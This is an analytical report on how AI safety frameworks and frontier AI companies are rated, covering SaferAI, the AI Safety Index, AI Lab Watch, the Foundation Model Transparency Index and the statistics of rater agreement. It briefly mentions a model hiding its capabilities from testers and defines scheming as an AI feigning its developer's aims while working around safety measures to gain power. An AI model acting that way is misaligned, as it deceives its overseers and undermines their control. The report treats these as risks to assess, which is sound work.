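The study checks whether a framework contains a commitment but doesn't judge the commitment's quality. A company could score highly for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also promise an outside audit and choose auditors with too little expertise or independence. To judge the quality of these commitments, a rater would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

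The scale rewards detail, which is only a rough sign of quality. Amazon scored highest on security for model weights, with 74%, after devoting nearly three pages to the subject and naming its encryption standards. xAI scored 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". The scores reflect how well each company described its security, so they don't establish that Amazon's is better, though it may well be. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company with strong practices and a brief framework, and overrate one that makes detailed promises it doesn't keep.

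They also describe their benchmark as aspirational. It represents what established risk management would require, and they did not expect any developer to meet it yet. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that the company is a third of the way to being safe, or that it has removed a third of the risk from its models. The scores are more useful for finding gaps in a framework and tracking how it changes over time.

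SaferAI also helped one of the companies it rated, G42, to write its framework. G42 is a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, and its framework came third. The study discloses this in its footnotes. Even if the scoring was scrupulous, a framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to contain what SaferAI looks for. For example, G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers, while no other company scored more than 25%.

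G42's scores make little difference to the overall findings. Without them the median would still be 18%, and the composite would fall by about 1.5 points. But G42's lead of three points over Meta and four over Google DeepMind is small enough that someone with no connection to the company should check it.

### Is aviation's standard fair to a young industry?

Defenders of the companies can reply that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, often by learning from accidents, while frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023. On this view, it is too early to hold AI developers to the standards of those industries, and their low scores reflect little more than the age of the field.

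SaferAI's own research lends this reply some support. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the ratings, also worked on *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers what rigorous, quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI should look like, and draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out open questions. A company can hardly calculate a reliable probability of catastrophe while specialists are still discussing how to do it. A zero for not publishing that figure is therefore accurate, but it is weak evidence that the company was negligent.

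Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a new field, but they doubt that AI developers can safely learn the way older industries did. An accident involving a biological weapon or an uncontrollable AI system could be irreversible or affect the whole world. Capabilities may also improve suddenly, before adequate safeguards exist, and an advanced model might hide its capabilities from its testers. If these concerns are right, the AI industry needs more preparation than aviation had at the same age.

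The difficulty of a field can also become an excuse for ignoring its worst risks. Cohere left autonomous and self-replicating AI out of its framework partly because it considered studies of these risks limited in their "methodological maturity". Uncertainty about a risk is a much better reason for not publishing a precise probability than for having no plan, particularly if the risk could be severe.

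Inexperience is a reasonable explanation for some of the low scores. The composite reaches 75% on governance but 39% on risk analysis. Within risk treatment, the best scores are 74% for security, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, and 40% for safeguards against misuse. One would expect this pattern if companies had mature methods to copy for some tasks and had to invent methods for others.

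Inexperience is therefore a fair defence for a company that cannot yet put a number on its risk tolerance, but it does not explain why the median score on governance is only 20%. A company needs no new science to appoint a risk officer, commission an internal audit or promise not to censor an outside evaluator. Even in the search for unknown risks, where every framework scored 10% or less, researchers had already published some methods that companies could have used.

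A rater could deal with this by reporting two scores, one for practices that other industries already use and one for practices that still need research. A low score on the first would show that a company had chosen not to adopt available practices. The second would mostly measure the state of the science, so readers shouldn't treat a low score on it as a judgement on one company. Some criteria would be hard to place, but if the rater published the list, companies could at least argue about where each one belonged.

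### Newer frameworks and legal standards

SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. By then, three of the five leading developers, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, had replaced the versions that the 2026 study scored, so its scores for them should not be taken as ratings of their current documents. OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025.

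Some of the revisions address gaps the study found. Meta's second version, from April 2026, covers loss of control and uses benchmark results to decide how serious some cyber risks are. The study had given Meta 0% for numerical thresholds of this kind, and the new version still has none for chemical and biological risks. The study had marked down Google DeepMind's earlier version for relying mostly on a single level of thresholds. The new version adds a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, though it still does not define either kind of harm in detail.

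Anthropic's changes are harder to score because it now has two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.2 by April 2026) requires regular risk reports that explain how its models could cause harm. But version 3 dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally, a promise that had helped it score 50% on halting development. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* defines large-scale harm as including more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage. "Catastrophic risk" means different things in the two documents, so a rater who reads only one could misjudge the company's risk tolerance. In its study, SaferAI scored only the scaling policy, which it considered more comprehensive.

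The figures in the compliance framework closely match those in SB 53. Assessors can now also use the law as an outside standard, which reveals differences that a comparison of wording could miss. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people and caused $5 billion in damage could count as catastrophic under the California law but fall below OpenAI's definition.

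The legal standards differ in how much they demand. According to the Future of Life Institute, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, while the EU's code asks for clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, an explanation of why they keep people safe, and a margin for error. A framework that clearly describes a lenient threshold could therefore satisfy SB 53 but might fall short of the EU's code. A rater who reports that a framework "meets the legal standard" has to specify which law, and whether that law requires a company to limit a risk or only to describe it.

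## The view that experts should judge the company as well as the document

A company can publish a carefully written framework even if its practices are careless, so some raters assess the whole company, including how it tests its models, who can stop a release, what harm its products have caused and how its leaders behave. They may also ask experts to weigh this evidence rather than use a formula fixed in advance.

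Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but they marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) and had suppressed dissent in other cases. This conduct matters because an employee who knew about it might stay silent, whatever protection the policy offered.

The argument for expert judgement is that fixed weights can hide how one practice depends on another. Suppose a rater gives equal weight to ten safeguards, and a company has all of them except a rule that stops executives from overriding the others. The company scores 90%, although its executives can set aside any of the nine safeguards it has. An expert could give it a much lower mark, but readers would have to trust the expert because there would be no calculation to check.

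### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index since November 2024. Its staff collect the evidence and outside experts do the grading. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July 2026, and the institute produced it in five steps:

1. It selected nine companies, mostly developers of the most capable models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.
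2. It chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains.
3. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.
4. Seven reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered, with written reasons if they wished. Not every reviewer graded every domain.
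5. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ down to 0 for F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
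| Safety frameworks | 4 | The four parts of risk management in SaferAI's criteria |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling much more capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on regulation |

Reviewers graded against absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A or an F. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, but the domains count equally, so a company's safety framework determines only a sixth of its overall score.

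### The grades and the reasons for them

The scores below come from the Summer 2026 edition and from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, published in December 2025.

| Company | Overall score, Winter 2025 | Overall score, Summer 2026 | Overall grade, Summer 2026 | Framework grade, Winter 2025 | Framework grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
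| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F | not rated | F |

Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They credited it with definitions, thresholds and tiers of risk, outside reviews of its risk reports, and an officer responsible for the policy. OpenAI lost credit because its leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers approved of how Google DeepMind matched its security measures to an established scale, but could not tell who had authority to make decisions and found no audit. Meta's analysis of how its models could cause harm impressed them, though they thought it inadequate on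 chemical and biological risks. xAI's framework had some useful thresholds but gave nobody defined authority to act on them.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing general safety commitments. A rater who scored only documents would have given both companies zero.

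In the other domains, reviewers considered facts that a framework would seldom reveal. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use" of the model. xAI failed on current harms after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale and digitally undressed people in photographs. Reviewers also saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said publicly and how Google acted towards legislators.

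A company can also alarm reviewers while keeping its promises. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published limits on military use prohibit fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but not help with choosing targets. News reports linked its technology to a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that such a use would not violate the company's limits because a human made the final decision. Someone checking compliance would have to accept that answer if the facts supported it. The panel could ask whether the limits were adequate, and it criticised the company for "questionable military engagements".

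### What changed in six months

The index shows an arrow next to a company whose letter grade has changed. OpenAI's arrow points down because its grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03, which took it across the boundary at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much (0.07), but its letter grade didn't change.

Changes to the panel could easily cause differences of this size. Eight people graded the winter edition. Two of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, did not return, and Robert Trager joined. If seven reviewers grade every domain, and someone who grades a third of a letter lower replaces one of them, every company's overall score falls by about 0.3 / 7, or 0.04, even if no company has done anything differently.

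The larger changes are harder to dismiss. Meta's score rose by 0.22, while xAI's fell by 0.52 and DeepSeek's by 0.55. Meta had published a fuller framework, and reviewers noticed that it was taking the risks of advanced AI more seriously. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which may account for part of any change in the current harms domain.

Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers may have cared more about the framework's detail or its provision for outside review. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how each reviewer weighed the retreat against the framework's contents.

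### AI Lab Watch, a rating by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch also assessed whole companies, but it used fixed weights and had no panel. Stein-Perlman launched it in April 2024 and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. Stein-Perlman listed actions that would make frontier AI safer, searched public information for signs that companies were taking them, and turned the results into percentages.

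Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard in 2025. The 13 July version of AI Lab Watch (2025) grouped the criteria into seven categories, whose weights reflected how important the actions were and how informative the criteria were.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
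| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Scheming means that an AI system pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. Meta scored 5% overall, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

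Because the weights are public, anyone can test how much they matter. If all seven categories had equal weight, the top three companies would stay in the same order, with scores of about 26%, 20% and 15%. Google DeepMind would overtake Anthropic only if a rater gave much more weight to scheming, security and planning, the three categories where Google DeepMind led. A similar check isn't possible within a domain of the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers have discretion.

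### The objections to AI Lab Watch

When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader named Anders Lindström called it "silly to give a score based on guesswork" and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman did not feel great about the numbers either, and had written on the site that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls". But Stein-Perlman thought they were much better than nothing and conveyed information that more cautious formats would lose. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of a very long text.

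Both sides have a point. A gap between 27% and 5% is informative even if each figure is off by several points, while a gap between 5% and 3% on security probably isn't. The AI Safety Index has the same problem. Its letter grades look less precise, but it also publishes scores to two decimal places, which put Z.ai (0.88) ahead of Alibaba Cloud (0.87).

In an earlier discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, one reader said that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because of its long experience. Stein-Perlman shared this impression but could not find objective criteria that would capture it using public information. Expert judgement seems better suited to this than a formula, but without evidence experts can do little better than a checklist. The Future of Life Institute did not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose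 enough about it.

Another reader complained that the site gave OpenAI no credit for promising 20% of its computing power to a safety team. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount might be a small share of the company's computing power by 2027, as it bought more. A third reader thought the site gave too much weight to what companies did and too little to their incentives. Staff at Google DeepMind, for instance, hold shares in a parent company with many other sources of income, so they have less to gain personally from rushing an AI product.

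Stein-Perlman expected a different project to reach a wider audience soon, with an established organisation behind it, recognised experts as scorers and criteria that more people could accept. The first AI Safety Index appeared seven months later and fits most of this description. AI Lab Watch has not been updated since 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its scores are too old to describe companies now. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and adds newer work.

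### Judging what companies choose to reveal

Assessing a company requires more information than assessing a document, and the company controls most of that information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

The survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, but it gives an advantage to companies that answer. xAI answered in winter but not in summer, and Meta did the reverse. Over the same period, xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D, while Meta's rose from D- to D+. Answering is one of the ten indicators in that domain, and the answers also provide evidence for other indicators, so a company that doesn't answer can lose marks more than once. However, the drop in information sharing accounts for only about a third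 of xAI's overall decline.

A reasonable argument for marking companies down for silence is that if raters gave secretive companies the benefit of the doubt, every company would have a reason to disclose less.

### Halo effects and the choice of reviewers

A halo effect occurs when a good general impression of someone raises their marks for unrelated things. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, and it got the best or joint-best grade in all six domains of the summer scorecard. A halo effect could explain this, but so could Anthropic being more careful than its competitors. Reviewers did distinguish between domains, giving Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, and giving Alibaba Cloud grades from C- for current harms to F for risk assessment. The institute could test for a halo effect by having separate reviewers grade each domain with the companies' names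 removed, although experts would recognise many of the models from the details.

Reputation can also work against a company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence contracts. But reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in their comments on Anthropic. Their discretion let them focus on the most prominent case, and may have led them to apply the indicator unevenly.

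The choice of reviewers matters because experts disagree about what is good enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on both panels, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. No company comes close to proving this, so a reviewer who strictly applied that standard would fail them all on existential safety. A reviewer who accepted the best methods now available might give the leading companies a B.

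The Future of Life Institute says it selected reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. But several of them take part in public arguments about the companies they grade. In a statement the institute published with the summer results, David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Sneha Revanur founded the advocacy group Encode. Encode's Nathan Calvin rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Strong opinions may come from knowing the subject well, and Krueger's statement may reflect the evidence. Still, agreement among people who share an outlook is weaker evidence, so the panel would be more convincing if it included some equally well-informed experts who were less worried.

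### Raters who campaign

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate AI developers. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan that the only solution was "binding safety standards on everyone". Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, called corporate self-governance inadequate on its own. Low grades support the case for regulation, and the institute chooses the indicators, assembles the evidence and appoints the reviewers.

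Companies score better on some of the indicators if they agree with a political position. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Its direct effect on the overall score is small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the score, or about 0.07 points out of 4.3.

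Another indicator, which is easier to defend, covers how companies respond to proposed safety laws. A company that promises to follow its own framework and then lobbies against any law that would enforce it gives people a reason to doubt the promise. But a company can also oppose a bill because it is badly written, so reviewers have to consider the company's reasons as well as its position.

The existential safety domain matters more, since it makes up a sixth of the total and reflects the institute's main concern. No company earned more than a D+ in it. A reader who thinks these risks are exaggerated can leave the domain out and average the other five. This raises the leading companies' scores but leaves the ranking almost unchanged, with only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud too close to rank. The institute's priorities therefore affect how badly the industry appears to be doing much more than the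 order of the companies.

An advocate's rating can still be right, and few people without strong feelings about AI safety would do this much unpaid checking of companies' claims. The institute publishes its evidence in full, so companies can point out errors. The ratings would be even more useful if the institute separately listed the indicators that depend on agreeing with its policy views.

### Companies in countries with different rules

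American developers tend to publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers deal more with laws, official standards and drafts of both. A rater who counts voluntary documents could therefore mistake a difference between legal systems for a difference in safety. For example, Chinese rules require companies to label AI-generated content, so a company there has little reason to publish a promise to label it, although its users get the same protection.

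The Future of Life Institute's answer is to brief its reviewers on Chinese regulation. The briefing explains five types of official document:

- national laws and rules, which can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover;
- local regulations, which mostly offer incentives such as subsidies;
- technical standards, which are formally voluntary but which regulators use to judge whether a company complies with the law;
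- drafts, which are not yet in force but show companies what to expect;
- policy guidance, which can influence who receives state support.

The evidence for each domain includes a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, along with provisions from the EU's code and American state laws. The institute doesn't tell reviewers how to use this material. It is unsure whether companies are more likely to follow their own promises, as in the United States, or drafts and standards that are not yet in force, as in China.

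Not everything in the briefing favours Chinese companies. It states that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but the tests it requires focus on cyberattacks. Chinese regulation therefore cannot explain why the institute found no details of biological or chemical risk tests for the models it examined from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. It also found none for the model from Mistral, a European company.

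Reviewers took the legal background into account. The institute says the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than any leadership of their own. However, reviewers criticised these companies for "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety entirely to the government. All three scored lower in summer than in winter, although reviewers had a briefing both times.

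Wealth and experience also make the comparison harder. Tegmark told Krishan that the top three might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and most experienced companies, and he declined to guess which. The index covers only nine companies, too few to separate these explanations.

Fair treatment depends on the purpose of the rating. Someone who wants to know how well the public is protected should credit a safeguard whether a law or a company's own policy requires it. Someone comparing the companies' own efforts should count only what each does beyond its legal duties, and apply the same rule to American developers now that California requires them to publish frameworks. The institute left this choice to its reviewers, so a single average may combine grades given for different purposes.

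## Do different raters give the same document the same score?

A company that gets a C for its safety framework might have got a B from a different rater. Two people can check how often this happens by scoring the same documents independently and comparing their scores. The organisations that rate AI guidelines and developers vary widely in whether they do this and how much they publish about it.

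### Percentages, kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of scores on which two raters match. It overstates how consistent the raters are when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check a guideline against 100 criteria and mark each one as met or not met.

| | Rater 2: met | Rater 2: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: met | 5 | 5 |
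| Rater 1: not met | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 criteria, which sounds impressive. But each rater marked 90% of the criteria as not met, so they would often have matched by luck. If they had handed out marks at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen "met" for 1% of the criteria (0.1 × 0.1) and "not met" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the raters did:

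kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is more informative than percentage agreement here because the raters agreed on only five of the 15 criteria that at least one of them thought were met. If the guideline had met about half the criteria and the raters had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Safety frameworks score badly on most of SaferAI's criteria, so percentage agreement would tend to overstate how well raters agree on those criteria.

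On a scale with more than two steps, weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters' scores are close but not identical. In the quadratic version, a two-step gap counts four times as heavily as a one-step gap.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores and works for any number of raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the documents rather than from differences between the raters or random error. If the documents contribute a variance of 90 and the raters and error contribute 10, the ICC is 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.90. If the same raters then score documents that are much more alike, with a variance of only 10, the ICC falls to 0.50 even though the raters are just as careful. Kappa and the ICC both depend on the documents as well as the raters, so comparisons between studies can only be rough.

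### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best published evidence on raters of AI companies comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. It measures how much developers disclose about their main AI model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Some concern guidelines directly, such as whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, its rules for acceptable use and its policy on protecting whistleblowers. A company can earn these points with a weak policy if it publishes the policy clearly.

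Two members of the research team score every indicator for every developer independently, then discuss their disagreements and settle on a final score.

| Edition | Developers | Indicator scores | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 14 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 13 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) also reports a kappa of 0.67 for the first edition. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", following a common convention, but it is much less impressive than 85.2% agreement. The two researchers usually disagreed because one had missed relevant information or because they interpreted an indicator slightly differently.

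The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives the agreement rate but not kappa. Kappa can be roughly estimated from the companies' average score, which was about 31 before they responded to the initial results. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, chance agreement would be 57% and kappa about 0.75.

Clearer indicators may explain some of the improvement. The old index gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, so a company could earn it with something as broad as "text generation". The new index requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained the model to have. But Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and assessed different companies and models, so nobody can tell how much the wording contributed.

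All these figures measure agreement among people who work together and helped to define the indicators. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) suggested that future editions might use scorers from outside the team to make the results more reproducible. The 2025 edition again used team members as scorers. Outsiders would probably agree less often because they would have to rely on the written definitions alone.

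### Finding the evidence

Two raters can apply a criterion in the same way and still give different scores because they have read different documents. The 2025 edition provides an unusual test of this. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers searched for public information themselves, had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 do the same, and compared the results.

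For the average company, the agent missed information that people had found for 8 of the 100 indicators, and found information that people had missed for 13. The agent was better at collecting scattered facts about how people use a model, while the researchers were better on training data and computing, which usually required a close reading of a few long documents. Some of the agent's finds only looked relevant, so people still had to check what it found. The searches differed on about a fifth of the indicators, more than the 10.6% on which the scorers disagreed, although not every difference between the searches would have changed a score.

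The companies' replies also affected their scores. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores, and companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average score then rose by 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. In 2023, when companies could only point to information that was already public, the eight that contested their scores gained an average of 1.25 points. Companies with staff to spare for this correspondence have an advantage regardless of how strictly raters score.

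Disagreement between scorers is still far too small to explain the largest differences in the index. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies averaged 78, the middle seven 36 and the bottom three 15. The order within the middle group is much less certain, because the initial scorers disagreed on nearly 11 indicators per company and most of the group's scores fell within a range of 20 points.

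### What other raters disclose

SaferAI rated twelve safety frameworks with a less independent procedure. Stelling and colleagues explain that one researcher first scored the criteria on risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second scored those on governance. Two others then reviewed every score, and the team repeated the process until disagreements were "minimal". Their account of the scoring includes no kappa or other measure of agreement.

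This kind of review catches careless mistakes, but it can't show how much two people would have differed if they had scored independently. A reviewer who sees a score of 25% with a reasonable explanation will often accept it, even if they would have given the text 50% without seeing that score. The best governance scores in SaferAI's study were also much higher than the best risk analysis scores, but different people scored the two subjects, so part of that gap could exist because the governance scorer was more generous. The reviewers checked that scores were consistent between companies, which does not rule this out.

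Small disagreements could also change the ranking. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Anthropic finished one point ahead of OpenAI, so three such changes in OpenAI's favour could reverse their order. Raising the median company from 18% to Anthropic's 34% would take about 40. SaferAI publishes its reasons and quotations, so others can measure agreement by scoring the same passages.

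Readers of the AI Safety Index cannot check whether its reviewers agree, because the Future of Life Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Seven Cs average 2.0, but so do an A, two Bs, a C, two Ds and an F. An average of 2.0 could therefore mean that the reviewers agree a company is mediocre or that they have no shared view of it.

Averaging makes a panel's result more reliable than one person's. For a panel of k reviewers, the reliability of the average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the ICC for a single reviewer. If r is 0.4, the average of seven reviewers has a reliability of (7 × 0.4) / (1 + 6 × 0.4) = 0.82. The index's averages could therefore be fairly reliable even if its reviewers often disagree, but outsiders can't tell without knowing r. The institute could publish the ICC, or the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without revealing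 who gave which grade.

AI Lab Watch had only one scorer, so there was no second score to compare. The AI Pluralism Index provides for two coders, but the coders could agree on every fact and still give different scores if one recorded missing information as unknown and the other recorded it as 0.

### Why medical appraisers report such high agreement

Researchers who rate medical guidelines with AGREE II routinely report how well their appraisers agree. *Rigorous Assessment of Guidelines on COVID-19-Related Thrombotic or Thromboembolic Disease* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports an ICC of 0.87 for four appraisers who scored 23 guidelines on blood clots in COVID-19 patients. The ICC was 0.85 with AGREE-REX, a companion instrument that rates the recommendations themselves. *Critical review on quality of methodology and recommendations of clinical practice guidelines* (Yin, Liang and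 colleagues, 2023) reports an ICC of 0.97 for four appraisers who scored 15 guidelines on inflammation around dental implants.

These results look much better than a kappa of 0.67, but the gap may be misleading. Neither paper's methods section specifies whether the ICC describes the average of four appraisers or a single one. If the figures are for averages, the formula for panels implies about 0.63 for one appraiser in the first study and 0.89 in the second. Someone relying on a single rater should expect the lower figures.

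The researchers also seem to have pooled the scores for individual items. Yin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.964 to 0.974, which is far too narrow for 15 overall scores but fits 345 item scores (15 guidelines × 23 items). Some items are easier to satisfy than others in almost any guideline. In the COVID-19 study, for example, guidelines averaged 65% for scope and purpose but only 38% for applicability. When all the appraisers' scores follow that pattern, the ICC rises, even if the appraisers disagree about which guideline is best.

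Medical appraisers nevertheless prepare in ways that raters of AI guidelines could copy. Those in the COVID-19 study practised online, then graded three randomly chosen guidelines before the formal assessment to make sure they understood each item the same way. AGREE II also comes with a manual that explains what to look for under each item. Practice shows where raters read an item differently, and a manual can specify the correct reading before formal scoring begins. If one rater thinks a company has "consulted stakeholders" when it has surveyed its customers, and another thinks the people consulted must include non-users, they will keep disagreeing across documents until somebody writes down which reading is correct.

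Neither study compared trained appraisers with untrained ones, so it's unclear how much of the agreement comes from training. Yin and colleagues describe their appraisers only as experienced. Appraisers can also agree because they learned the same habits from one another, and the two studies share an author.

### AI systems as raters

An AI model can score hundreds of documents cheaply and without fatigue, which would remove some causes of human disagreement. But models also differ in how strict they are, as Zietsman found with three models that scored the same instruction files, and their scores can depend heavily on the prompt.

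*ChildAI-Gov* (Sigalapalli, Liang and Crivellaro, 2026) scored 57 policies from makers of educational technology on how well they respect children's rights. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored each policy on five dimensions, and so did a program that searched for expected keywords. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.25. They differed most on transparency, where the keyword program gave the policies an average of 6.1 out of 10 and the model gave them 3.3. One policy got 6.0 from the keyword program because it used the right vocabulary, but 1.0 from the model, whose score depended on whether a child could understand the policy.

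The two methods look for different things, so the low correlation isn't a sign of careless scoring. It is a good reason not to substitute a keyword count for reading the policies. It also doesn't show that the model read the policies correctly. Sigalapalli and colleagues were still designing a study in which children's rights experts would score some of the policies without seeing the system's results.

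Their other experiment shows more about how instructions affect scores. When they asked the same model to score all five dimensions at once, without a detailed grading scale, the average score was 72.5 out of 100. Their full system, which combined the model's scores with the keyword scores, averaged 43.7. With a pass mark of 75, 25 policies would have passed under the simple request and none would have passed under the full system.

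Most of this correction must come from a scale that defined each band of marks, an instruction to grade strictly, and a separate judgement for each dimension. The researchers credit most of it to "grounding", which means giving the model relevant passages from laws and official guidance, but the average rose by only 1.7 points when they removed only those passages. The keyword scores can't explain the correction either, because the model's part of the full system averaged just 41.0 by itself.

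A scoring manual can therefore greatly raise or lower a model's scores. It affected their ranking less, since the lenient and strict scores had a rank correlation of 0.65. Nobody has established which level is right, so a pass mark means little unless the rater publishes the scoring instructions.

### Four models and ten companies

*Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (Kokubu, 2026) tested whether different models agree when scoring sustainability reports and similar publications from ten Japanese companies. Companies use these documents, like AI guidelines, to describe their own good intentions. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek read the same 20 to 30 extracts for each company, scored three criteria from 1 to 5, and listed the extracts that supported each score.

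| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with external standards | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Explicit numerical targets for cutting emissions | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Systems for tracking progress | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The models agreed most on external standards, probably because a report either names a recognised standard or doesn't. They agreed less on numerical targets, which is more surprising because a number should be easy to spot. However, the models had to judge how explicit the targets were, and one might accept a target for 2050 that another marked down for having no interim goal.

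The rank correlations are similar for all three criteria, so the models mostly agreed on which companies were better but disagreed about how many points to give. DeepSeek's model, for example, scored about 0.4 points higher than the others. A researcher could correct for a model that consistently scores high by comparing ranks, or by having every model score a few reference documents first.

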